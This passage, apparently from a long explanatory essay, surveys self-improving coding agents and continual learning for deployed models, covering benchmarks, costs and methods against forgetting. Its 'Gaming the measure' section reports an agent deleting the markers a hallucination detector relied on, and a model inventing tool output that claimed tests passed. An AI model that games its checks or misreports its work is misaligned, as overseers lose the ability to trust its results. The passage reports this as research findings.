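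The comparison has two weaknesses. The paper reports repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The budgets also differed. The full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions with a fixed editor or no archive cost about $10,000 each. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, so the difference is probably largely because more of the full system's agents reached the longer tests. The version with a fixed editor might have improved further with another $12,000, though its progress had already slowed.

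### Gaming the measure

In another experiment, an agent defeated the test in premise 3. When Claude's context window held a long record of tool use, the model sometimes made up a command and its result instead of calling the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix this problem.

To detect imitated tool calls, the harness added special markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent scored up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks, for using real tools and avoiding such imitations.

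Over 150 rounds, agent 96 made honest progress and scored 1.67. Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its line of descent. It had removed the code that wrote the markers the detector used to find invented tool calls, despite an instruction not to change the markers. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector could no longer find them.

The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and they report that gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding it didn't prevent gaming, because the detector relied on markers written by the program the agent could edit. The shop would face the same problem if its agent could edit the code that recorded the analyst's corrections.

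### A good agent need not be a good ancestor

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025), by Maxime Robeyns and colleagues, searches for a better agent by building on the best one so far. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how the system tests its agents and makes the best one the editor. One sub-agent reads the archive and proposes an improvement, another writes the code, and a separate check follows. Unlike Meta-Harness, which relies on an outside coding agent, this system uses the same agent to do the tasks and edit the code.

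Zhang and colleagues tested a version of their system that imitated this approach by always building on the best agent. It scored about 10 points lower on each benchmark, as the table shows. In the line that led to their best SWE-bench agent, a child scored below its parent twice, at rounds 4 and 56. A system that always built on the top scorer would probably have abandoned that line.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues published in 2025, rates an agent by its descendants instead. Its measure combines the performance of the agent's whole clade, a term from biology that here means the agent and all its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Wang's team proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the system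 has to estimate it.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a similar measure. They take the difference between each descendant's score and the ancestor's, multiply it by 0.6 once for each generation between them, and average the results.

Suppose agent A scores 50% and has three children, which score 48%, 46% and 50%. The differences are −2, −4 and 0, so A's growth score is

$$\frac{0.6 \times (-2 - 4 + 0)}{3} = -1.2.$$

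Agent B scores only 40%. It has children at 46% and 44%, and a grandchild at 52%. Its growth score is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 4 + 0.36 \times 12}{3} \approx 3.4.$$

A is the better agent to use today, but B is the better one to build on, and one of B's descendants has already overtaken A. This complicates premise 4 because the best coder is not always the best ancestor, so coding skill and the ability to improve are not the same thing.

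### Letting the agent change how it makes changes

Outside coding, premise 4 is even less plausible. An agent that improves at writing poetry doesn't become better at editing its own program. *Hyperagents*, two of whose authors had worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, therefore combines a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the code, including its own. The meta agent starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the program.

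They tested the design on predicting whether conferences had accepted AI papers, and on writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on rewards for walking, then had to write one to get the robot's body as high off the ground as possible. A reward that makes the robot jump works better than the obvious one, which makes it stand tall. The table gives median scores from five runs on tasks the agents had not practised.

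| Version | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as designed for coding | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents clearly beat the version with a fixed meta agent. It also scored higher than the version people had adapted by hand, though not by a statistically significant margin, and it needed no manual adaptation. On Polyglot, where the original system already suited the task, Hyperagents and the original improved by about the same amount.

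The initial agent scored zero on paper review because it gave its answer in the wrong format, so an unknown part of the rise to 0.710 came from learning how to submit an answer.

The meta agents also built tools for themselves. Some kept a table of scores from earlier versions, and some kept notes on what had gone wrong. In one run, a version accepted 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. The meta agent had added a check for lopsided answers, and after the agent corrected the fault, accuracy rose to 63%.

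The most direct test of whether the agents had become better at making improvements used a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. Zhang and colleagues took agents from the earlier runs, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a good grader.

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 |
| The task agent | 0.100 |
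| The meta agent | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, so what it had learned about improving agents on tasks involving papers and robots also applied to mathematics. This is better evidence for recursive self-improvement than the Darwin Gödel Machine's results, where the same program did the coding tasks and edited the agent, which makes it hard to separate getting better at editing agents from getting better at coding.

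However, this is evidence only that earlier experience gives agents a head start, not that it raises the score they can eventually reach. When the researchers let the meta agent keep changing and ran the system for 200 rounds, agents with the earlier experience reached 0.640 and agents starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. A human-written grader scored 0.670. When the system started from that grader, it raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

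Even here, people control much of the search. The agents can't edit the tests, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. In a side experiment, the researchers let them replace a random choice of parents with rules of their own. The agents' rules led to an average score of 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule. With five runs of each, none of these differences was statistically significant.

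Improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and the paper states that it has not shown self-accelerating improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, reaches the same conclusion about the field. Some systems have improved how they produce later changes, but only in limited settings.

### Improving the tools that train the model

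AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a similar search for a different purpose. A person supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini models propose edits, and the system keeps promising versions to build on. The program is normally somebody else's algorithm, not AlphaEvolve's own code, so premise 4 plays no part. For example, finding a better way to schedule jobs in a data centre doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at programming.

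AlphaEvolve's results were nevertheless useful outside any benchmark. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method for that case, which dated from 1969. A scheduling rule it wrote recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. It also made a piece of code used to train Gemini 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1%.

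With that last improvement, AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini, the model that writes its edits. Further speed-ups to the same code could save little more. If a 23% speed-up saves 1% of the total training time, the code took up only about 5% of that time, so even making it instantaneous would save no more than that 5%. A faster training run also produces the same model sooner or more cheaply, and the developer has to use the savings for further training before the model gets better.

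### What the next version inherits

A child in the Darwin Gödel Machine inherits its parent's code and runs on the same model. In the notation used earlier, each round changes $c$ and leaves $\theta$ alone. If $J(\theta, c)$ is the agent's average score, then no amount of searching can take it above

$$\max_c\, J(\theta, c),$$

the score of the best possible program around that model. Nobody can calculate this limit, but swapping the model gives some idea of how much depends on it. Zhang and colleagues took the initial agent and the best evolved agent and ran both on models other than the one that had attempted the tasks during the search. In the Polyglot search, o3-mini attempted the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits.

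| Benchmark and model | Initial agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used for tasks in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini (used for tasks in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

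The SWE-bench results strongly support premise 1. The newer Claude model did no better than the old one in the initial harness, but gained 40 points in the evolved one. Code that an agent writes for itself can evidently also help a newer model than the one it was written for, just as GEPA's prompts could help a second model.

The Polyglot results give little support to Zhang and colleagues' claim that the gains there are general too. With either Claude model, the evolved code added little more than one percentage point. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the initial agent raised the score from 14.2% to 35.6%, a larger gain than 80 rounds of self-modification produced. Much of the evolved code may have made up for weaknesses peculiar to o3-mini.

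An agent could in principle raise the limit by rewriting the program that trains its model. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests this as a next step but does not attempt it, because each edit would need a training run before anyone could test it. The paper's system had already taken two weeks to test 80 edits to ordinary code.

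## Why do developers want models that keep learning after release?

Developers have both technical and commercial reasons to want a model that learns from its work. Such a model might get steadily better at a job, and its customers would find it harder to leave for a rival. The technical case is strongest for jobs where experience is hard to write down. For many other jobs, notes and a larger context window may do almost as well without changing the weights.

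### Learning on the job

People often become useful at work only after months of practice. Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, who founded the start-up Engram, want a model to know a company the way an employee does after several years there. They plan to put a team's knowledge directly into the model's weights, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*.

The fullest case for models that keep learning after release is an essay by Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the models five out of ten, which he considered impressive. But they stayed at that level, while his human editors kept improving because they noticed small things and worked out what his audience liked.

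Patel compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by letter. One student tries to play, fails, and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play from scratch. Patel thinks no set of notes would be good enough, because each student has to practise.

Models do learn within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its early suggestions were bad, but they improved after he rewrote a paragraph himself. The model lost that understanding of his style when the session ended. Summarising the session only partly solved this problem. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid an optimisation after condensing a session because the summary left out the reason for it. Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

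His argument assumes that models fall short mainly because they don't learn, and that text can't convey the experience they're missing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes the first assumption in a reply to Patel's essay. He thought agents in 2025 failed at most useful tasks because they were confused or bad at acting. This objection gets weaker as models improve, because the inability to learn then accounts for more of their remaining failures. Greenblatt also thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problem, but that nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product.

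In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the second premise. He argues that Patel could give the model a set of his past edits at the start of every session, and that Claude Code could record the reason for an optimisation as a comment in the code. The saxophone example also leaves out that a developer can send in the same student, in the same state, as often as necessary. Mowshowitz adds that an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency, while hardly anyone has put that much work into training an AI tool for one job.

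Playing the saxophone is an extreme example, since even expert players can't put much of the skill into words. Most office work mixes skills that are hard to describe with facts that fit in a note.

### Tasks that nobody can replay

In June 2026, Patel returned to the subject in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He asked why models have improved more slowly at using a computer than at writing code. A program can easily check the results of both kinds of task, for example whether the right item is in a shopping basket.

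He answers that a good training task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of an agent can attempt it from the same starting point. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Copies of popular websites would solve that problem, but building them takes a lot of human work.

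Nobody can recreate a court case, an election or a new business and rerun it with one decision changed to see its effect. The result may also take years to arrive. GRPO trains a model by comparing several attempts at the same task, so the model would learn nothing from a single attempt.

This makes a good case for *sample efficiency*, the ability to learn a lot from a few examples, but a weaker one for continual learning. Updating a model after release would give it access to real court cases, but wouldn't enable it to learn much from any one of them. Patel estimates that models in training are a millionth as sample-efficient as humans, and a model that learned at that rate would learn little from a year in a law firm.

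Companies are betting instead that skills from simulated tasks will carry over. After enough varied practice, a model might learn an unfamiliar business within one session. Patel calls this an open question, and his evidence against it is thin. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones, and admits he may be reading too much into it. Trouble with long contexts is weak evidence about whether practice at office tasks prepares a model to run a company.

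Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed make a more general argument that they call the "big world hypothesis". Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes it as the view that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations. Both men have a stake in the argument because they founded a company to build agents that keep learning.

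Greenblatt expects developers to compensate for poor sample efficiency with scale. They can build many practice environments and use a lot of computation to learn from scarce feedback. They can also train on more data than any person could see, because every copy of the model benefits from one training run.

### What deployment reveals

Some mistakes appear only when people use a model for real work. Patel compares current models to a brilliant graduate student who has done endless case studies but never an internship. Deployment exposes a model to an organisation's unwritten habits, the requests people actually make, and its own typical errors.

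Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) explain in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that more training data can't remove this problem, because real data always contain rare cases that the training set missed, and the world keeps changing. If the shop introduces a new kind of refund next year, the model's training won't have covered it.

Patel also claims that a laboratory uses 30% to 50% of its computing power for *inference*, or running the model for users, which currently does nothing to improve the model. This claim can be checked against figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks spending on AI.

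| Company and year | Research and training | Inference | Share going to inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024, from press reports | $4.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2024, using Epoch AI's estimate for research and training | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | about 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |

The two OpenAI rows probably differ because the press reports spread some research spending over several years. Epoch AI derived the Anthropic figure from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, assuming that all the remaining costs were for inference. Patel's range is therefore about right, though its lower end may be a little high.

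It is less fair to call this computation wasted, because it produces the answers that customers pay for, and their payments help fund training. Learning from the sessions would also take more computation, to judge each session and adjust the weights. The records of the sessions mostly go unused, but they are useful only if there is a way to tell which sessions went well. Many users don't say, so the model would still need a verifier.

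### The cost of retraining

Today, developers usually update a model's weights by training a new version. Dupoux and colleagues describe this as outsourcing the model's learning to human experts, who collect the data, choose the training method and rebuild the model when it no longer suits its surroundings.

The final training run accounts for only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that the runs behind OpenAI's released models in 2024 cost about $500 million, or 10% of its spending on computing for research and development. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and basic research. OpenAI would still have most of those costs if its models kept learning, because somebody would have to find better designs.

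A better reason to want continual learning is to avoid having to wait for the next model to incorporate a correction made today. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* adds that retraining improves a model's general understanding of the world but not its knowledge of the current situation. Notes can supply some of that knowledge.

Frequent updates could also make a model more expensive to run. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Patel explains that a set of weights runs efficiently only when it handles thousands of requests at once. He estimates that DeepSeek V3, a large open model, needs more than 2,400. A big company could generate enough requests to justify its own constantly updated weights, but a single user with a private copy might need over 100 times as much computation per answer. The extra computation would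 be much smaller if each user's lessons fitted into a small add-on to shared weights.

### Products that improve with use

If a model learned from its users, the company with the best model would attract more users, learn more from them, and pull further ahead. Patel expects this to change how companies release models. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but released it to the public only in June. If companies were competing to learn from deployment, such a delay would mean losing four months of experience with public users, during which a rival with a worse model could catch up.

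Customers would also find it harder to switch suppliers. A programmer can now start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. Once a model has learned how a company works, switching would be like dismissing an employee with months of experience and training a replacement. Patel expects AI companies to charge more as a result. They might offer discounts to customers who let the model train on their sessions, and withhold the best models from those who refuse.

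These commercial benefits depend partly on where the lessons are stored. Customers can take their notes to a rival, so a company could have reason to prefer weight updates even for lessons that notes would store just as well.

The advantage of having more users depends on how much each additional user teaches the model. According to a passage quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, the returns would diminish. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth might learn nothing important that the others hadn't. If so, a smaller company could learn most of the same lessons. A reader replies that many jobs involve a long series of rare problems, in which case extra users would remain valuable for longer.

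### Experience in research

AI companies particularly want to automate AI research, a job people get better at with experience. Over several years, researchers learn which ideas tend to fail, which results look suspicious and when to abandon a project. Together, agents already carry out far more research tasks than any one person could, but most of what an agent learns in one session is not carried over to the next. A model that combined the lessons from all these sessions would have more research experience than any person.

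Patel extends this to the whole economy. Copies of one model could work in different jobs and pool what they learned, so the model would in effect learn every job at once. He thinks such a system might quickly become superintelligent even if its algorithms didn't improve further. Greenblatt adds that reaching superintelligence this way might take longer if learning from few examples required a lot of computation.

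Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast expects agents to become better programmers than any human first. This would speed up AI research, and that research would then produce continual learning. Greenblatt also expected AI research to be fully automated before models could match the best human learners. In mid-2025, Patel gave even odds that a model would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, while Kokotajlo gave even odds for the end of 2028.

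The disagreement is about whether agents need experience of their own to do good research. If Kokotajlo is right, agents with little experience can still find out how to learn from it. But if good research judgement comes only with practice, companies may have to solve continual learning before agents can do good research.

### Could a longer context window be enough?

Developers might not need to change a model's weights if its context window could hold everything a worker learned in six months. Epoch AI estimates that eight months of computer use, including what was on the screen, would take about 10 billion tokens. Text and audio alone might take only 40 million tokens for several months of work, which is still roughly 300 books of 300 pages each.

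An agent can save much less than this. *Prosaic Continual Learning* imagines a model with a context window of one million tokens, half of which it needs for the task at hand. If each task adds 1,000 tokens of notes and the agent does ten tasks a day, the other half lasts for

$$\frac{500{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 10} = 50 \text{ days}.$$

By then the developer might have released a better model, which could inherit the notes and condense them. The essay concedes that notes don't raise a model's general intelligence, so that would improve only with each new model.

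Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025) that learning of the kind Patel describes doesn't matter for the path AI is already on. In another essay, he says that search helps make up for fixed weights because a model can look up what has changed. He also doubts that companies can plan on solving continual learning. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* argues that reasoning models came from pushing an already promising idea 10 or 100 times harder, while major progress in continual learning would require an unexpected scientific breakthrough.

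Mowshowitz goes further and argues that even the models of 2025 could transform the economy without continual learning. Companies would reorganise work around what models do well, instead of fitting them into jobs designed for people. This answers Patel's claim about economic effects, but it leaves open whether a model could do a whole job as well as an experienced person.

Patel raises two problems with relying on context. A model has to store intermediate results for every token in its window, so the memory it needs grows as it learns from more people. He also thinks compressing experience into weights helps models generalise, as compression helps people, because a learner with limited room must find the pattern behind the details. A model that keeps everything in context might recall each revenue question perfectly without working out the rule about refunds.

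A bigger context window would not be enough to replace further training. The model would also have to learn as much from reading about an experience as it would from training on it. The agents discussed earlier often gained only a few points from saved lessons, and some ignored the lessons or applied them to the wrong task, even though the window had plenty of room for them.

### Eight methods compared

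Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, compared methods that change the weights with methods that leave them alone. They used Qwen3-8B without its reasoning mode, and tested two methods of each of four kinds:

- **Prompts.** GEPA and ACE rewrite the model's instructions or playbook.
- **Supervised training.** SFT trains the model on correct answers. SDFT does so too, but also holds the model close to its own previous version.
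- **Reinforcement learning.** GRPO rewards correct attempts. SDPO compares preferred and rejected answers written by the previous version.
- **Compression.** Cartridges trains a small add-on that condenses a text, and In-place TTT adjusts some weights for each input and then resets them.

The model met a series of stages in order, and the researchers tested it on every stage after each one. Like Chen and colleagues, they measured how much later training damaged earlier abilities. They also measured forward transfer (FWT), or whether training helped with stages the model hadn't reached, where Chen and colleagues had counted only harm. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on stage $j$ after training on stages 1 to $i$, with $R_{0,j}$ the accuracy before any training. For $K$ stages,

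$$\mathrm{FWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=2}^{K}\bigl(R_{k-1,k} - R_{0,k}\bigr).$$

If a model starts at 50% on stage 4 and reaches 54% after training on stages 1 to 3, that stage contributes 4 points.

When the three stages were unrelated tasks (tool use, then finance questions, then biology questions), GEPA improved quickly on finance but lost almost all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks. The compression methods forgot less than GEPA but learned little.

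The results were different when facts changed. The researchers took monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, trained the model on facts that had changed between copies, and tested it on both changed and unchanged facts. Scores ran from 0 to 1, based on how closely an answer matched the correct one. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, reaching 0.24 in the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO improved on the changed facts by an average of 1.6 points out of 100 without a similar drop on unchanged facts.

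SDFT may have failed partly because the researchers changed the teacher. In the original method, the teacher is the same model with a worked example in its context. The researchers instead used the model from the previous stage, so training pulled the new model back towards outdated facts.

The third test used company reports from 2015 to 2020, and the model had to predict whether each company's share price would rise in the following 30 days. Its accuracy began at about 50%, no better than guessing. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, but each later average covers fewer years, so the last is the least reliable. GEPA, ACE and GRPO all got worse at predicting future years. Share prices are a noisy signal, and GRPO can easily reward a bad judgement that happened to give the right answer.

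The last test was closest to an agent's normal work. In an imitation of Gmail, agents carried out chains of tasks such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight Qwen model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-weight model failed every chain longer than one step until the researchers trained it on successful attempts by a stronger agent. After training, it completed 40.0% of three-step chains but only 6.7% of ten-step ones. The test doesn't establish whether playbooks or training work better, because the two models differed and the smaller one learned from a stronger agent.

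Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompts alone are not enough in most of these settings and that different kinds of change require different methods. The evidence for the second conclusion is stronger, because no method was best in every setting and a prompt method learned the changed facts best. The researchers also didn't test looking up a changed fact, which is the obvious alternative to training. They acknowledge that larger models, or models in reasoning mode, might behave differently. Such models might also make better use of notes.

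### A different design

Dupoux and colleagues think neither longer contexts nor more frequent training is enough. They write that AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" once deployed. This is true of the weights, but an agent can still learn by keeping notes. They want a system that decides for itself what to learn from and how, and they divide the work among three parts.

System A learns by observing and predicting, as a language model does when it trains on text. Babies also learn this way. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost that ability, so human learning can involve forgetting too. System A works well with large amounts of data, but it cannot choose the data it needs and has difficulty separating causes from coincidences.

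System B learns by acting, as a child does when learning to walk. It can discover new solutions but needs a great many attempts. System A can make this easier by simplifying raw observations. In one experiment the paper describes, an agent learned Atari games from a compact summary of the screen about as well as one that received the exact state of the game.

System M controls the other two systems. According to The Indian Express's *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, it monitors signals such as uncertainty and prediction errors, then selects what to focus on and whether to explore or practise. In the shop, it might select the analyst's correction to learn from, have the agent check similar columns, and ignore a hundred routine queries. Engineers make many of these choices by hand when they prepare a training run.

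The researchers propose developing System M through a process like evolution. Simulated agents would live millions of lifetimes with different versions of it, and the process would favour versions whose agents learned quickly in unpredictable surroundings. The researchers have not tested this with an experiment, and it would require simulators that run faster than real time and include realistic physics and social behaviour.

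Patel doubts that anyone can build such simulators for business or politics. System M might not need them, because it only has to learn how to learn, and that skill could carry over from a simpler world to the real one. But AI companies similarly assume that skills will carry over to the real world when they train current models on simulated tasks.

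## Why is it hard to keep updating a deployed model?

Training a deployed model on something new can damage what it already does well, because the same weights serve many abilities. Researchers have found several ways to limit the damage, but all have drawbacks, such as storing old data or limiting how much the model can learn. Learning during deployment is also hard, partly because most conversations end without feedback on how well the model did, and some users would deliberately teach it something harmful.

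### How new training erases old abilities

In each training step, the program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error on the current examples, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Abilities that those examples don't exercise don't affect the calculation.

A model with two weights can show the effect. Suppose its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In task A, the inputs are 3 and 1 and the correct output is 4, so the weights $(1, 1)$ solve it. In task B, both inputs are 1 and the correct output is also 4, but the same weights give 2.

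Because the two inputs in task B are equal, training on B raises both weights by the same amount until they reach $(2, 2)$. The output for B is now correct, but the output for A has risen from 4 to $3 \times 2 + 2 = 8$. The weights $(0, 4)$ would have solved both tasks. Training on B alone didn't find them because $(2, 2)$ was closer and solved B equally well.

A language model's thousands of abilities overlap in billions of weights. *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* notes that catastrophic forgetting can occur in any algorithm that updates shared weights using only the current batch of data, even if it learns slowly.

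Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, measured how training a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on one subject damaged its other abilities. They trained it on expert answers to chemistry questions, and its accuracy on new chemistry questions rose from 32.1% to 66.2%. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 74.3% to 35.3%, and its score on a programming test fell from 65.8% to 54.8%. Its score on a common-sense test rose by 2.6 points, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the harm.

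SEAL's model also lost what it had learned from earlier passages as it learned new ones. Saved notes can interfere with each other too, but a developer can delete one and leave the rest intact. Restoring a model's old weights removes everything it has learned since.

### What deployment adds

Developers regularly retrain models without ruining them, but they choose the data and test the result before anyone uses it. They have much less control over the data when a model learns from its users.

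The shop's analyst may close the window after an answer because she got what she needed or because she gave up. A thumbs-up would show that she liked the answer, but she might like a wrong revenue figure if she didn't know it was wrong. A model trained on approval could therefore learn to sound convincing even when it is wrong.

Other feedback arrives late. If the agent recommends in August that the shop order more winter coats, the shop won't find out until March whether that was wise. By then the weather and hundreds of other decisions will have affected the result. A model that updates every week will also have changed about 30 times, so the version that gave the advice will no longer be in use.

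The most useful sessions often contain private information. The shop may want its agent to learn from its accounts without a competitor's agent revealing them. Models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, so a developer can't safely pool all its customers' sessions. If it trains a separate model for each customer, each one learns from far less data. The developer also has to store every model. At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-weight model takes up 14 gigabytes, so copies for 10,000 customers would need 140 terabytes. Running the copies would cost more than storing them, because each one runs efficiently only when it handles many requests at once.

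Users can also corrupt the model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* warns that if a model updated after every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily make it racist. Even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training eventually.

Each update also produces a model that nobody has tested. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. Small losses of ability are hard to detect. If a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, the test needs about 12,800 questions for a one-point drop to equal two standard errors, assuming the old and new versions make mistakes independently. A daily loss of a tenth of a point would go unnoticed each day but add up to 10 points in 100 days. The developer therefore has to compare each version with a much older one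 as well as with the previous one.

### Replaying old data

The simplest remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. In the two-weight example, training on both tasks at once leads to $(0, 4)$, which solves both.

Replaying old data requires the developer to keep it, which may be impossible if it belongs to customers. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add that the amount to store and replay grows with the number of tasks. If each update replays every earlier batch in full, 100 updates require training on $1 + 2 + \dots + 100 = 5{,}050$ batches, compared with 100 without replay. Replaying a small sample takes less compute but protects rare abilities less well.

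Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) say in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that replay is also harder to arrange for modern language models. Developers train these models in several rounds with different purposes, so they have to preserve general knowledge from one round and the habit of following instructions from another.

### Protecting important weights

Kirkpatrick's team, at DeepMind, proposed a method that doesn't need the old data during new training. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) holds each weight near its old value, as if with a spring, and uses a stiffer spring for weights that matter more to the old task. While the model learns task B, the training program minimises

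$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\bigl[F_1(\theta_1 - a_1)^2 + F_2(\theta_2 - a_2)^2 + \dots\bigr].$$

Here $L_B$ is the error on task B, $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $a_i$ is its value after task A. $F_i$ estimates how much task A depends on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of task A relative to task B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect this to work because large networks have many sets of weights that solve a task, so a set that solves B probably lies near the solution for A.

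In the two-weight example, $F$ is the square of each input in task A, so it is 9 for the first weight and 1 for the second. With a small $\lambda$, training ends near $(1.2, 2.8)$. These weights solve B but give 6.4 for A, which is closer to the correct answer of 4 than the 8 from ordinary training. The penalty applies to each weight separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that lowering the first weight would make up for raising the second.

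Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. The network learned many of them in sequence with only a modest rise in errors. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved the first task fairly well but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. The team also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, where each game added at most 1 point to the total score, for play at or above human level. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, while agents with EWC learned several games. The agents with EWC also replayed recent experience and had a few weights reserved for each game, so EWC wasn't their only protection against forgetting.

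The penalties accumulate as the model learns more tasks. *Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning* reports that maintaining performance on old tasks became harder as their number grew. A language model has too many abilities for a developer to calculate $F$ for each one, so the developer would have to estimate it from a sample of data, which might miss important abilities.

### Adding a small set of new weights

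Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, $W$ has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, meaning that $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the adapter has 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many.

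Adapters work well for separate customers because each customer can have its own adapter on the same shared model. Transformer estimates that an adapter takes up about as much memory as a short iPhone video, and reports that Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way. If an adapter turns out badly, the developer can remove it, which restores the original model exactly.

However, the adapter changes the model's calculations for every request while it is in use, so freezing $W$ doesn't prevent forgetting. Its small size also limits how much it can learn. Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues that found LoRA forgets less than full training but also learns less. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which is useful for changing a recipe but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

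### Changing only a few memory slots

Sparse memory finetuning is meant to give a model more room to learn while changing fewer weights at a time. Jessy Lin, a founder of Engram, led the work. Her team replaced part of one layer in a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots. For each token, the model looks up only a few slots and combines their contents. When the model is trained on a new fact, the training program counts which slots the model used and changes only those specific to that fact.

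The program chooses them with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document. A slot's score is its share of the current lookups, multiplied by a factor that falls as the slot appears in more of 1,000 batches of ordinary text. Suppose one slot accounts for 2% of the lookups and appears in 10 of the ordinary batches. Its score is

$$0.02 \times \ln\frac{1{,}001}{11} \approx 0.09.$$

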